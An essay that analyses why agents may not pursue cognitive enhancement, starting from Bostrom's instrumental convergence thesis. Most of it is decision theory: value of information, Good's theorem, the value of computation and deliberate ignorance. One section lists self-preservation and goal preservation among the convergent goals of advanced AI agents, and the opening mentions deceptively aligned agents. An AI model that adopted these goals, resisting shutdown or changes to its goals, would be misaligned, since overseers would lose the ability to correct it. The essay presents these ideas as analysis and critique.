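# The instrumental value of cognitive enhancement, and why agents may not pursue it

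## What it means to say that greater intelligence serves almost any goal

Cognitive enhancement is any improvement in an agent's intelligence or rationality, lasting or temporary, by any method. An agent is anything that has goals and acts to reach them, such as a person, an organisation or some computer programs. Several philosophers and AI researchers hold that almost every agent has a reason to want enhancement, because an agent that thinks better will usually find better ways of getting what it wants, whatever that is.

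If greater intelligence serves almost any goal, the behaviour of actual agents is puzzling. Most adults seem to put little effort into becoming smarter or more rational. People with drug addictions seem even more puzzling, because they pursue one goal with great persistence. Yet Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner write in *Drug addicts and deceptively aligned agents* that these people do not actively seek enhancement, presumably because it is harder to get than other useful things. That may be right, but an agent might also not seek enhancement because it would gain little from it or has never thought about it. It helps to state the original claim exactly before choosing between these explanations.

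### Goals, means and enhancement

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A thing has instrumental value for an agent when it helps the agent reach its final goals. A means can lack this value either because it doesn't work or because it serves a goal the agent doesn't have. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* illustrates the idea with an umbrella. Someone who wants to stay dry has an instrumental reason to put the umbrella up, but has no such reason if the umbrella is full of holes. Someone who would rather get wet has no such reason either.

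A convergent instrumental goal is a subgoal that would help agents with a wide range of final goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such goals to fuel, which almost all drivers need sometimes, wherever they are headed. Other means, such as umbrellas, are useful for only a few goals. The idea predates the term. Sharadin finds it in the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that there are "primary goods" which any reasonable person would want, whatever their conception of a good life. Some philosophers make a claim closer to the one about intelligence when they say that people ought to believe what the evidence supports because accurate beliefs are useful for nearly any purpose.

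Most forms of cognitive enhancement are ordinary. In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) count education, meditation, caffeine and drugs as enhancement, along with external aids such as software and the World Wide Web. By this broad definition, nearly everybody enhances their thinking a little, for example by drinking coffee before an exam. The puzzle is why agents stop where they do, when going further would apparently help with almost everything.

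Bioethicists often use "enhancement" more narrowly. In *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, Carter and Pritchard describe the usual distinction between therapy, which corrects a specific defect, and enhancement, which improves thinking without repairing anything. This distinction matters in debates about which treatments are permissible, but it makes little difference to instrumental value. A person who regains a lost ability to concentrate can use it in the same way as a person who acquires an unusual one. The broad definition covers both, so it is better for asking why agents do or don't seek improvement. It is also the only one that fits people whose drug use has already impaired their thinking.

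### Intelligence and rationality

Many psychologists distinguish intelligence from rationality, although the two words are near synonyms in everyday speech. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) argue that IQ tests directly measure neither instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing effective means to one's goals, whatever they are, nor epistemic rationality, which is holding beliefs that fit the available evidence. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) treat intelligence as a set of capacities, including working memory and perceptual speed. They describe rationality as drawing on those capacities and on habits of thought, such as collecting information before making up one's mind.

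A small puzzle shows the difference between having a capacity and using it. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people answer 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The right answer is 5 pence. Stanovich and West report that when the psychologist Shane Frederick gave the problem to students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard, many got it wrong. These students could surely do the arithmetic, but they didn't stop to do it.

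Other mistakes come from missing knowledge. Stanovich and West describe a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every real case but also gives a false alarm for 5 percent of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the chance that they have the virus is about 2 percent. Out of 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 of the other 999 will get a false alarm, so about 1 in 51 positive results is a real case. The most common answer, however, is 95 percent. A patient who makes this mistake may accept a risky treatment for a disease they almost certainly don't have. Learning to do the calculation would be a cognitive enhancement, and it would serve the patient's goals without raising their IQ.

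Researchers disagree about how closely rationality is tied to intelligence. Stanovich and West put the correlation between intelligence and performance on a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at roughly .20 to .35. Squaring those figures shows that differences in intelligence statistically account for only about 4 to 12 percent of the differences in scores. But Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reported findings that tie rational decision-making so closely to general intelligence that making illogical choices might just be another sign of lower intelligence. Even if the twin study is right, it doesn't settle much about enhancement, because two abilities can be correlated across a population while a particular method, such as a statistics course, improves only one of them.

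### Bostrom's claim

The best-known statement that enhancement serves almost any goal comes from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper about what advanced artificial agents would want. Bostrom argues there that several instrumental goals are convergent. Attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. The list has five entries:

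1. staying in existence
2. goal preservation, which means keeping one's present final goals from being changed
3. cognitive enhancement
4. better technology
5. more resources

Bostrom counts cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal because "improvements in rationality and intelligence will tend to improve an agent's decision-making", which makes the agent more likely to achieve its final goals.

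An agent chooses among the actions it can think of, based on its beliefs about what each one would lead to. A better reasoner predicts those results more accurately and may also think of actions that a worse one would miss, so its choices will tend to serve its goals better. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the goals are, so it applies equally to someone who wants to cure a disease, win at chess or rob a museum.

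How obvious this claim is depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Under that definition the claim is close to a truism, because skill at choosing means to one's goals helps one reach them in most circumstances. The claim is less obvious, and needs more evidence, when the improvement is a higher IQ score or a better memory. The bat-and-ball students, for example, were highly intelligent in the IQ sense, but this did not help them with that problem.

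Bostrom allows for exceptions to the claim. He writes "tend to" and "a wide range", and his paper names agents for whom greater intelligence would be worth little. As Sharadin points out, finding one odd goal that enhancement doesn't serve therefore does not refute the claim. Exceptions count against it only if they are common or include the agent one is interested in.

### From having it to seeking it

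Bostrom's full thesis is that certain attainments would help agents with many different goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The second claim is a prediction about what an agent will do, while the first is about what would happen if it were smarter.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that even if greater intelligence would help an agent achieve its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will likely pursue it. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to secure it, and he might fail anyway. Gallow argues that predicting whether an agent will seek enhancement likewise requires considering the costs and risks of the attempt and what else the agent could be doing, as well as the benefit.

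A little notation makes the gap visible. Let *B* be how much better the agent would do, judged by its own final goals, if it simply woke up enhanced. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt at enhancement works. Let *C* be the expected cost of the attempt, including its opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same time, effort or money. Leaving aside partial successes, the two halves of the thesis come to this:

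- Enhancement is valuable to have if *B* > 0.
- Enhancement is worth pursuing if *p* × *B* > *C*.

Suppose that a demanding course of training would be worth 100 units to someone if it enhanced their intelligence, but it has a one in five chance of working and would take a year they could spend on something else worth 30. Enhancement would be very valuable to this person, but the attempt has an expected benefit of only 20. That is less than the 30 they would give up, so a rational person would turn it down, even if they were ambitious.

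Gallow also warns that the phrase "will be incentivised" is ambiguous. People often say that an agent will be incentivised to gain some advantage, and conclude that it will try. The phrase could mean that the agent would benefit from having the advantage, or that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it. Only the second reading lets us predict what the agent will do, and it is much harder to establish.

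One possible reply is that the gap closes for very capable agents, because enhancement and resources would cost them much less. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is already assuming something about the agent's desires. I think this answer is good but limited, because *p* and the number of hours a given improvement takes don't depend on what the agent desires.

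Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain attainments would make an agent's final goal more likely to be realised, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those attainments. Thorstad notes that many later writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit also holds.

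Thorstad doubts the step for a different reason from Gallow's. Agents usually have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others to advance one. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Enhancement rarely requires anything so drastic, but it can also conflict with an agent's other goals. A father may prefer to spend his evenings with his children even though he knows that evening classes would help his career. In the notation above, the loss to his other goals is part of *C*.

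The two philosophers' versions of the second claim also differ. Gallow asks whether pursuing enhancement would be instrumentally rational, while Thorstad's Goal Pursuit predicts what agents will do. A perfectly rational agent would do what is instrumentally rational, but people often don't, and they may fail to seek an enhancement whose benefits would far outweigh the effort. An agent's inaction is therefore weak evidence about how valuable enhancement would be to it or how hard enhancement is to get.

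### Why an agent might not try

At least five explanations are available when an agent makes little effort to improve its thinking.

1. Enhancement costs too much or is unlikely to succeed. Bostrom mentions the time and effort of acquiring knowledge, and the extra storage or processing that it may require.
2. Enhancement is worth little to this agent, for instance because it can already get reliable advice from experts.
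3. The benefits are too distant. Agents often show delay discounting, which means giving a reward less weight the later it comes, and the rewards of study or training tend to come late.
4. The agent doesn't notice the benefits. Bostrom observes that an agent is more likely to recognise what would be instrumentally valuable to it the more intelligent it is. If so, some of the agents with the most to gain will be among the least likely to see it.
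5. Enhancement threatens the agent's present goals. An agent that expects to want different things after the change has a reason to avoid it, as a devout person might avoid a philosophy course for fear of losing their faith.

Several of these can be true of one agent at once, and an observer may not be able to tell them apart. Someone who finds a course too expensive and someone who has never heard of it both stay at home. Difficulty is also hard to judge in isolation, because whether something is too difficult depends on the benefit it brings. People will put up with years of medical school for a career they value enough.

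To explain why an agent does not pursue cognitive enhancement, it makes sense to first estimate how valuable enhancement would be to the agent, and then check whether its goals or situation make it an exception. The next steps are to estimate how difficult enhancement would be for that agent and to look for evidence that distinguishes difficulty from the other explanations.

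## Estimating what better information and better thinking are worth

Bostrom expects agents to want cognitive enhancement because it would improve their decisions. To estimate its value to a particular agent, we therefore need to estimate how much it would improve that agent's decisions. The theory of this value is most complete for information, so we start there and then extend it to thinking.

The value of a piece of information is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding with it than without it. An agent can calculate this before it knows what the information will be. For example, a patient can decide whether a scan is worth having by considering what they would do after each possible result.

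Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts and can first look at some evidence. Let P(*e*) be the probability that the evidence turns out to be *e*. Let EU(*a*) be the expected utility of act *a*, which is the average of how good its possible outcomes are by the agent's own goals, weighted by their probabilities. Let EU(*a* | *e*) be the same average once the agent has learned *e*. Then:

Value of information = Σₑ P(*e*) × maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) − maxₐ EU(*a*)

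The term before the minus sign is the agent's expected value if it gets the information first and then picks the best act given what it finds, averaged over the possible findings. The term after it is the agent's expected value if it picks the best act now. As Bostrom notes, information that will never affect any of an agent's decisions therefore has no value to that agent.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that, for an ideal agent, free evidence never has negative value. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms finds earlier versions in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics and in two manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Those pages appeared in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

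The proof takes four steps.

1. Let *a*\* be the act the agent would choose now, so that EU(*a*\*) = maxₐ EU(*a*).
2. The expected utility of *a*\* now is the average of what it would be after each possible result: EU(*a*\*) = Σₑ P(*e*) × EU(*a*\* | *e*). This is because the agent's present probabilities are themselves averages of the probabilities it would have after each result.
3. Whatever the result, the agent can still choose *a*\*. The best act after learning *e* is therefore at least as good as *a*\*, so maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ EU(*a*\* | *e*) for every *e*.
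4. Averaging both sides over the possible results gives Σₑ P(*e*) × maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ EU(*a*\*). The left side is what the agent expects from looking first, and the right side is what it expects from choosing now.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes this as comparing the maximum of an average with an average of maxima, where the average of maxima can never be smaller. The gain is positive if some possible result would make a different act strictly better than *a*\*, and otherwise it is zero.

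The theorem is about expectations. Evidence can mislead an ideal agent on a particular occasion, and the agent will then regret having looked. It also needs several assumptions:

- The evidence costs no money, time or effort.
- Collecting it changes nothing that matters to the decision. Striking a match to find out whether it is dry would break this rule.
- The agent is sure that it will revise its probabilities correctly, by Bayes's rule, and then choose the act with the highest expected utility.
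- The agent values knowledge only as a means, so it doesn't mind knowing the answer.
- Nobody else treats the agent differently because of what it knows.
- The probabilities of the possible states of the world don't depend on which act the agent chooses, or on whether it looks.
- Exactly one of the listed results will occur, and that result is everything the agent learns.

Some of these assumptions fail in ordinary life, and free information can then leave a person worse off. The assumption that people revise probabilities correctly matters most for enhancement. For instance, a patient who misreads a positive test for a rare virus might have been better off without the test. Learning to read such results would make every later test the patient took more valuable.

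### An example with one decision

A machine has broken down. The fault is in the pump with probability 0.6 or in the valve with probability 0.4. A mechanic has time to replace only one part and earns 100 if it is the faulty one. Without more information, the mechanic should replace the pump, which earns 60 on average.

Now suppose the mechanic can run a free test that identifies the faulty part 80 percent of the time, whichever part it is. If the test points to the pump, the probability of a pump fault rises from 0.6 to about 0.86. If it points to the valve, the probability of a valve fault rises from 0.4 to about 0.73. The mechanic should therefore follow the test either way, and will be right 80 percent of the time. The expected payoff is 80, so the test is worth 20.

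This figure can also be reached by counting the repairs that the test would change. Out of 100 breakdowns, 40 will be valve faults, and the test will catch 32 of them. The mechanic would have got all of these wrong without it. But 60 will be pump faults, and in 12 of these the test will wrongly point to the valve and spoil a repair that would have gone well. The mechanic gains 32 repairs and loses 12, which leaves 20 more successes per 100 breakdowns. The same sum for other tests looks like this:

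| Accuracy of the test | Repairs gained per 100 by following it | Repairs lost per 100 by following it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 22 | 27 | 0 |
| 60% | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 70% | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| 80% | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A test that is right 55 percent of the time would do harm if the mechanic followed it, so the mechanic should ignore it, and it is worth nothing. At 60 percent the gains and losses cancel out. Even when such a test points to the valve, a valve fault is no more likely than a pump fault, so replacing the valve is never the better choice. (A test that was right less than 40 percent of the time would be useful again, because the mechanic could do the opposite of what it indicated.)

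### Why a small first improvement can be worth nothing

The accuracy in this example could equally be the mechanic's own skill at diagnosis. A beginner whose diagnoses are no better than a coin toss gains nothing by improving to 55 or even 60 percent, because replacing the pump every time works at least as well. Above 60 percent, each percentage point is worth 1.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that something similar holds in a wide class of decisions. Chade and Schlee (2001) explain and extend this result in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. Under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when the agent has none. Unless the information is entirely useless, its value must therefore rise at an increasing rate over some range, instead of showing the diminishing returns economists expect of most goods.

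In the mechanic's case this happens because there are only two acts. Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that when an agent has finitely many acts worth considering, each is best for a range of beliefs. If the agent's belief is well inside one of these ranges, evidence that moves it only a little doesn't change which act is best.

The result also covers agents who can adjust their acts by any amount. An agent with no information does the same thing whatever signal it receives, so slightly changing the probabilities of the signals doesn't affect how well it does. A slightly informative signal leads the agent to adjust its act slightly, but when payoffs vary smoothly with the act, a small move away from what was already the best act barely changes the expected payoff. Suppose a forecaster loses money in proportion to the square of their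 error, and the signal and the quantity being forecast are normally distributed. If their correlation is 0.1, using the signal removes only 1 percent of the expected loss. A correlation of 0.2 removes 4 percent, and 0.5 removes 25 percent.

This matters for agents that improve gradually. Suppose the mechanic faces one big repair and can train beforehand to raise their accuracy from 50 percent to at most 80 percent, in five-point steps that cost 2 each. All six steps would cost 12 and be worth 20, but the first two cost 4 and return nothing, so a mechanic who judged each step by its immediate return would never start. Chade and Schlee mention two related consequences, that agents will not buy small quantities of information and that they will tend to specialise in producing it. Likewise, one would expect some people to learn a subject properly, others not to learn it at all, and few to learn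 just a little.

An important exception to the result is that an undecided agent can benefit immediately from a small improvement. If pump and valve faults were equally likely, the mechanic would expect 50 without a test, and a test that was right 55 percent of the time would be worth 5. Chade and Schlee point out that when several acts are tied for best, even a small change of belief can settle the choice. They regard their conditions for zero value as strong, but also think zero value is difficult to rule out in a general model.

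The other exception depends on what counts as a small amount of information. Whitmeyer measures the amount by how far the agent's beliefs can be expected to move, and assumes the agent gets the most useful information of any given amount. Under these assumptions, the first increment always has positive marginal value. For example, a test that gives no reading 95 percent of the time but otherwise reveals the faulty part with certainty is worth 5 percent of 40, or 2. The earlier test, which always gave a reading but was only 55 percent accurate, was worth nothing. So a mechanic who learns to recognise one unmistakable symptom of a valve fault benefits immediately, while one who becomes slightly more reliable on every job may not.

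### What further thinking is worth

Collecting evidence takes time, and so does working out what it means, so Good's theorem does not imply that agents should always collect more. An ideal agent has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows, so it would learn nothing by thinking. But a mechanic who has observed all the symptoms may still need twenty minutes to see what they imply.

Thinking changes an agent's beliefs much as evidence does, and Skyrms shows that Good's theorem extends to it. The agent must trust the process, in the sense that its present probabilities equal the average of those it expects to have afterwards. Free thinking of this kind never lowers expected utility either. The value of computation is the corresponding measure when thinking has a cost:

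Value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the thinking

The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea in 1991 as a way for programs to decide what to compute. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that their definition assumes the agent will keep thinking for as long as that is best, and weighs the benefit of the whole sequence of computations against the time and computation it uses. When no computation has positive value, the agent should stop and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts a driver who meets a sudden obstacle, and reaches that point almost immediately, with someone choosing a retirement investment, who should think for much longer.

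The definition accounts for more than the next step, and this can change whether thinking is worthwhile. Suppose the mechanic has no test but can think through the symptoms one at a time. Each symptom points to the right part 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, and costs 1 to think through. One symptom is worth nothing, as the table shows. But if two symptoms both point to the valve, the probability of a valve fault rises to 0.6, and the mechanic should switch. This happens 24 percent of the time and is worth 20 when it does, so two symptoms together are worth 4.8 before costs. The mechanic can stop if the first symptom points to the pump, so the expected cost is about 1.5. Thinking is then worth about 3.3 after costs, although the first step alone would not have been worth its cost.

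Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove in *Selecting Computations* that an agent who looks only one step ahead never thinks when it shouldn't, but tends to stop too early, because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. They also prove that the best policy performs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. Perfect information is worth 40 to the mechanic, so if thinking through each symptom costs 1, the best policy covers at most 40 symptoms on average. If each one cost 50, the mechanic should replace the pump without thinking through any.

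This limit holds on average, but not in every case. Hay and colleagues describe a choice in which the evidence may keep balancing out, returning the agent to where it started. Each time, the agent is right to continue, because it can't recover the effort it has already spent. It may therefore end up putting more effort into the decision than the decision was worth.

More often, further thinking still helps, but not enough to justify the computation. *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* (2013) plots the value of the decision and the cost of computation as separate curves, with the net value as the gap between them. An agent should stop thinking where the gap is widest, which can be long before further thinking stops improving the decision.

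Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and Done* that this explains why people's answers to some questions vary widely, even though the median is close to what an ideal reasoner would say. For example, when asked how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes, people answer as though each had imagined only one or two cakes. This can be reasonable, because imagining more cases takes time that they could spend on other decisions.

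Suppose someone has to choose between two options again and again, and given what they know, one option has a 70 percent chance of being right. They can't see this probability directly, but they can imagine cases, each of which favours the better option 70 percent of the time. If they imagine one case and follow it, they will be right 58 percent of the time. If they imagine three and follow the majority, they will be right about 61 percent of the time. Suppose also that each imagined case takes one second and each choice takes another ten seconds to carry out. In an hour, someone who imagines one case per choice makes about 327 choices and gets about 190 right, while someone who imagines three makes about 277 and gets about 170 right. The extra thought makes each choice more likely to be right, but it takes enough time that the person makes fewer right choices in the hour. If each choice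 took a minute to carry out instead, imagining three cases would be slightly better than imagining one.

### How limits on thinking affect the estimate

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this trade-off into a general method for explaining how people think. They define the best way of making a decision as the one with the highest value of:

expected utility of the result − expected opportunity cost of the time and mental resources it uses

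The researcher specifies the problem, guesses which mental operations are available and how much time and effort each takes, and derives the best method that a human brain can carry out. The researcher then compares this method with how people behave and revises the guesses where the two don't match. Many apparent errors then look more sensible. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from may take the second one, because it pays at least $5.50 whatever happens, and never look at the other five. This saves effort, though they may miss a better gamble.

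Lieder and Griffiths think that people make most decisions with good methods that evolution, development and learning have already found, rather than by calculating all this each time. They also say that it is too early to know how close people come to the ideal, but they cite one kind of task in which people fall short of it. When people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and earn points for both speed and accuracy, they surprisingly collect more evidence than would earn them the most points, so more thinking would make them worse off.

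The method takes an agent's limits as fixed and finds the best way of living within them. This suggests two ways for enhancement to help. It can help an agent make better use of its abilities, as when someone learns which decisions deserve more thought, or it can loosen the limits themselves, as a better memory or faster thinking would. The first kind is worth little to people who already use their abilities well, however limited those abilities are, but the second can still help them. Faster thinking saves time on decisions the agent already thinks about and makes further thought worthwhile on others. If the mechanic could think through a symptom in half the time, for instance, the upper limit on how many to consider would double.

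### From single decisions to a general ability

A test helps with one decision, but an ability helps with every later decision that draws on it. Its worth is the sum of the gains:

*B* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × (*V*ᵢ with the enhancement − *V*ᵢ without it)

*B* is the benefit of being enhanced, as before. *V*ᵢ is how well the agent expects to do in decision *i*, minus what the agent gives up by thinking about it, and *w*ᵢ is the weight the agent gives to something as far in the future as decision *i*. The sum covers all the decisions the agent expects to face while the enhancement lasts.

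Suppose training would raise the mechanic's accuracy from 60 to 70 percent, which adds 10 per repair. A mechanic who does one such repair a week for 30 years will do 1,560, so the training is worth 15,600 if later gains count in full. It is worth 1,040 to a colleague who retires in two years, and 20 to a householder who expects only two more breakdowns. The stakes of each decision matter as much as the number of decisions. The same improvement in accuracy would be worth 10,000 in a single decision with 100,000 at stake, about two thirds of its value over 30 years of repairs.

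The weights can also change the answer. If the mechanic discounts future gains by 5 percent a year, the 15,600 shrinks to about 8,000, and at 20 percent to about 2,600. Suppose the course costs 5,000 and has an even chance of working. Its expected gain is 7,800 without discounting, about 4,000 at 5 percent and about 1,300 at 20 percent, so it is worth taking in the first case but not in the other two.

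So far every repair has had the same odds. In reality some faults are obvious before any diagnosis and others are close calls, which changes what a small improvement in diagnosis is worth. Suppose the probability of the likelier fault ranges from 50 to 100 percent across repairs, with every value equally common. Diagnosis changes the mechanic's choice only on jobs where it is more accurate than assuming the likelier fault. As the mechanic's accuracy rises from 50 percent, diagnosis affects more jobs and adds more to each one. If *q* is that accuracy as a fraction, the average gain per repair is 100 × (*q* − 0.5)².

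Going from 50 to 55 percent is now worth 0.25 per repair rather than nothing, because the mechanic will meet some close calls. That adds up to 390 over the 1,560 repairs. Going from 70 to 75 percent is worth nine times as much, at 2.25 per repair, or 3,510 in all. If this pattern is common, agents who are already skilled have more to gain from the next improvement than beginners do, at least until there are few mistakes left to correct. The exact figures depend on how often close calls come up, which an observer would have to find out for each agent.

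Adding up separate gains can understate the total when one improvement makes others easier. A student who learns to read faster will also learn most later subjects faster. But counting every important decision in someone's life would overestimate *B*. Many of those decisions would be the same after the enhancement because the best option was already clear, so they add only the time saved in making them, if any.

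## Checking for goals and situations in which greater intelligence is worth little

The total value that enhancement adds to an agent's decisions can be close to zero, or even negative for some agents. Bostrom claims that enhancement serves almost any goal but lists several such exceptions, and other writers have found more.

### Agents with little to gain

An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for its own intelligence. For the mechanic in the earlier example, training that raised accuracy from 60 to 80 percent would be worth 20 per repair. But if the manufacturer's engineer will diagnose any fault over the phone for free and is right 95 percent of the time, the mechanic should follow the engineer even when they disagree. The mechanic will then earn 95 per repair on average with or without the training, so the training is worth nothing.

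The benefit of consulting experts depends on knowing whom to trust. Suppose a mechanic can call only one of two engineers, one right 95 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, and can't tell which is better. The advice will be right 72.5 percent of the time on average, so learning to identify the better engineer would raise that by 22.5 percentage points. People who rely on doctors, lawyers or financial advisers are often in this position. Experts replace some of a person's own thinking, but they make skill at choosing experts more valuable.

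Some improvements in rationality correct faults that do the agent no harm. Suppose someone believes there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 percent chance that it will stay dry. These beliefs are incoherent, because the two probabilities should add up to 100 percent. A bookmaker who noticed could sell this person two tickets for £6 each, one paying £10 if it rains and the other paying £10 if it doesn't. Each ticket looks fair to the buyer, but together they cost £12 and pay back £10 whatever the weather. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and often use it to argue that rational beliefs must obey the rules of probability. Bostrom points out that someone who never meets such a bookmaker, or who never bets, loses little by leaving the fault alone and saves the effort of correcting it. But they might gain a lot from forecasting the weather more accurately.

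The sea squirt has even less to gain from greater intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, because it no longer needs to process much information. The adult has almost no decisions left for a brain to improve, and brain tissue takes energy to maintain.

The cases of the engineer and the sea squirt are consistent with Good's theorem, which allows evidence to be worth nothing even when gathering it takes no resources. A brain does take resources, so the sea squirt is better off without part of it. The theorem doesn't apply to the person with incoherent beliefs, because its proof requires coherent probabilities.

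### How knowing more can do harm

In standard economic models, an agent can look at information privately and process it perfectly, so it has no reason to avoid free information. *The zoo of models of deliberate ignorance* therefore covers cases in which a standard assumption fails.

In the simplest case, an agent may want not to know something. A reader of detective stories wants to be surprised, so learning the murderer's name in advance spoils the book. Good's theorem assumes that the agent values knowledge only as a means, but this reader also wants ignorance for its own sake. Greater intelligence could spoil books too, if the reader worked out every ending by the third chapter. This would be harder to avoid than an ordinary spoiler, because people can refuse to read a review but can't easily stop noticing clues.

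Knowledge can also harm an agent through other people's reactions. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound one is worth £10,000 to the buyer and £8,000 to the seller, and a faulty one is worth £4,000 to the buyer and £2,000 to the seller. If neither knows which it is, they can agree on £6,000 and each expect to gain £1,000. Now suppose the buyer knows that the seller has inspected the car, but can't verify what the seller found. The seller would accept £6,000 only for a faulty car, so the buyer will offer no more than £4,000. A sound car then goes unsold and a faulty one might sell for £3,000, which cuts the seller's expected gain to £500. A secret inspection would have raised it to £2,000, because the seller could have kept a sound car and sold a faulty one for £6,000. The seller loses only because the buyer knows about the inspection. This breaks Good's assumption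 that nobody treats the agent differently because of what it knows.

Looking for information can itself send a signal. Someone who orders a paternity test shows their partner that they have doubts, whatever the result.

The economist Thomas Schelling applied similar reasoning to rationality in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A negotiator can do better by giving up options, because a threat or promise is more credible when its maker can't back out. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows the enemy that it won't retreat. Schelling also observed that a threat can't deter someone who can't understand it, so being obviously rational can be a handicap in a conflict. Bostrom adds that an agent may miss good deals if others don't trust it to keep its commitments. It may then have a reason to make keeping them a final goal, and to let others verify that it has this goal. But intelligence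 also helps agents find ways to bind themselves, such as a well-written contract, so a cleverer negotiator won't necessarily do worse overall.

Information can also harm an agent because of what the agent will later do with it. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) studies an agent with time-inconsistent preferences, so it may later want to abandon a plan it now prefers. The agent consumes something without knowing how much this will affect its future welfare, but can find out for free. The paper shows that an agent that can't commit itself in advance may stop learning before it knows everything.

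In a simplified example, a holidaymaker can sunbathe tomorrow for a pleasure worth 4, but this will cause skin damage years later that is equally likely to be 6 or 14. The holidaymaker gives everything after the present day half weight. Today the pleasure and the damage get the same weight, so sunbathing looks like a mistake at either level of damage. Tomorrow the pleasure will count in full and the damage will still count for half. Without more information, the holidaymaker will count the expected damage of 10 as 5 and stay in the shade. But a holidaymaker who learns that the damage is only 6 will count it as 3 and sunbathe, which is a mistake by today's standards because the damage exceeds the pleasure by 2. If the lower figure were 3, learning it would help, because sunbathing would then be worthwhile by today's standards too.

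Good's theorem assumes that after looking, the agent will choose the best act. Here the agent's later choice isn't the best by the standards it has when it decides whether to look. Carrillo and Mariotti treat the agent at each point in time as a separate player in a game. They prove that every equilibrium with strategic ignorance is better for all the players than the one with complete learning.

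People also avoid information for the opposite reason, to indulge themselves with less guilt. In *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58 percent of subjects chose to ignore free information about the calories in a meal, and at-risk subjects ate significantly more as a result. So we can't assume that people who avoid information are serving their long-term goals. The holidaymaker wouldn't need to stay ignorant with better self-control, so that case is an argument against information but in favour of enhancing self-control.

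*Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (Buchak, 2010) describes situations in which the risk that evidence will mislead outweighs the gain if it doesn't. These situations arise for agents that dislike risk more than expected utility theory allows. Such an agent might value a gamble at its worst outcome plus each possible improvement on that outcome times the square of the improvement's probability. An even chance of 100 or nothing would then be worth 25 to it instead of 50.

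Suppose an agent can choose between a safe investment, whose return it values at 60, and a risky one, which is equally likely to give a return it values at 100 or at 0. A free report predicts how the risky investment will turn out and is right 80 percent of the time.

| Plan | Chance of 0 | Chance of 60 | Chance of 100 | Expected utility | Value to the risk-averse agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
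| Take the safe investment | 0% | 100% | 0% | 60 | 60 |
| Take the risky investment | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Read the report and follow it | 10% | 50% | 40% | 70 | 55 |

An agent that maximises expected utility should read the report, which is worth 10 to it. The risk-averse agent should refuse, because there is a 10 percent chance that the report will wrongly favour the risky investment and leave the agent with nothing. Planning to read the report and then ignore it wouldn't help, because after a favourable report the agent would value the risky investment at 64 and no longer want to stick to the safe one. Good's theorem assumes that agents choose by expected utility, so it doesn't apply to this agent.

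Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if this kind of risk aversion is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even from the standpoint of accurate belief. A defender of expected utility theory could take that as a reason to doubt that such risk aversion is rational.

Gallow describes an agent, Sia, who wants only paperclips but gives some up to remain ignorant, because someone has predicted her choice. Yesterday, a predictor who is never wrong gave her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would later hand one back, and none otherwise. She can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Suppose she follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. If she knows the prediction, handing back a paperclip is only a loss, so she will refuse, and the predictor will have foreseen this and given her nothing. If she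 doesn't know it, handing one back is good news, because it means she received the 100, so she will do it. She ends up with 9 paperclips if she stays ignorant and none if she doesn't. The example violates Good's assumption that the probabilities of the possible states don't depend on what the agent chooses.

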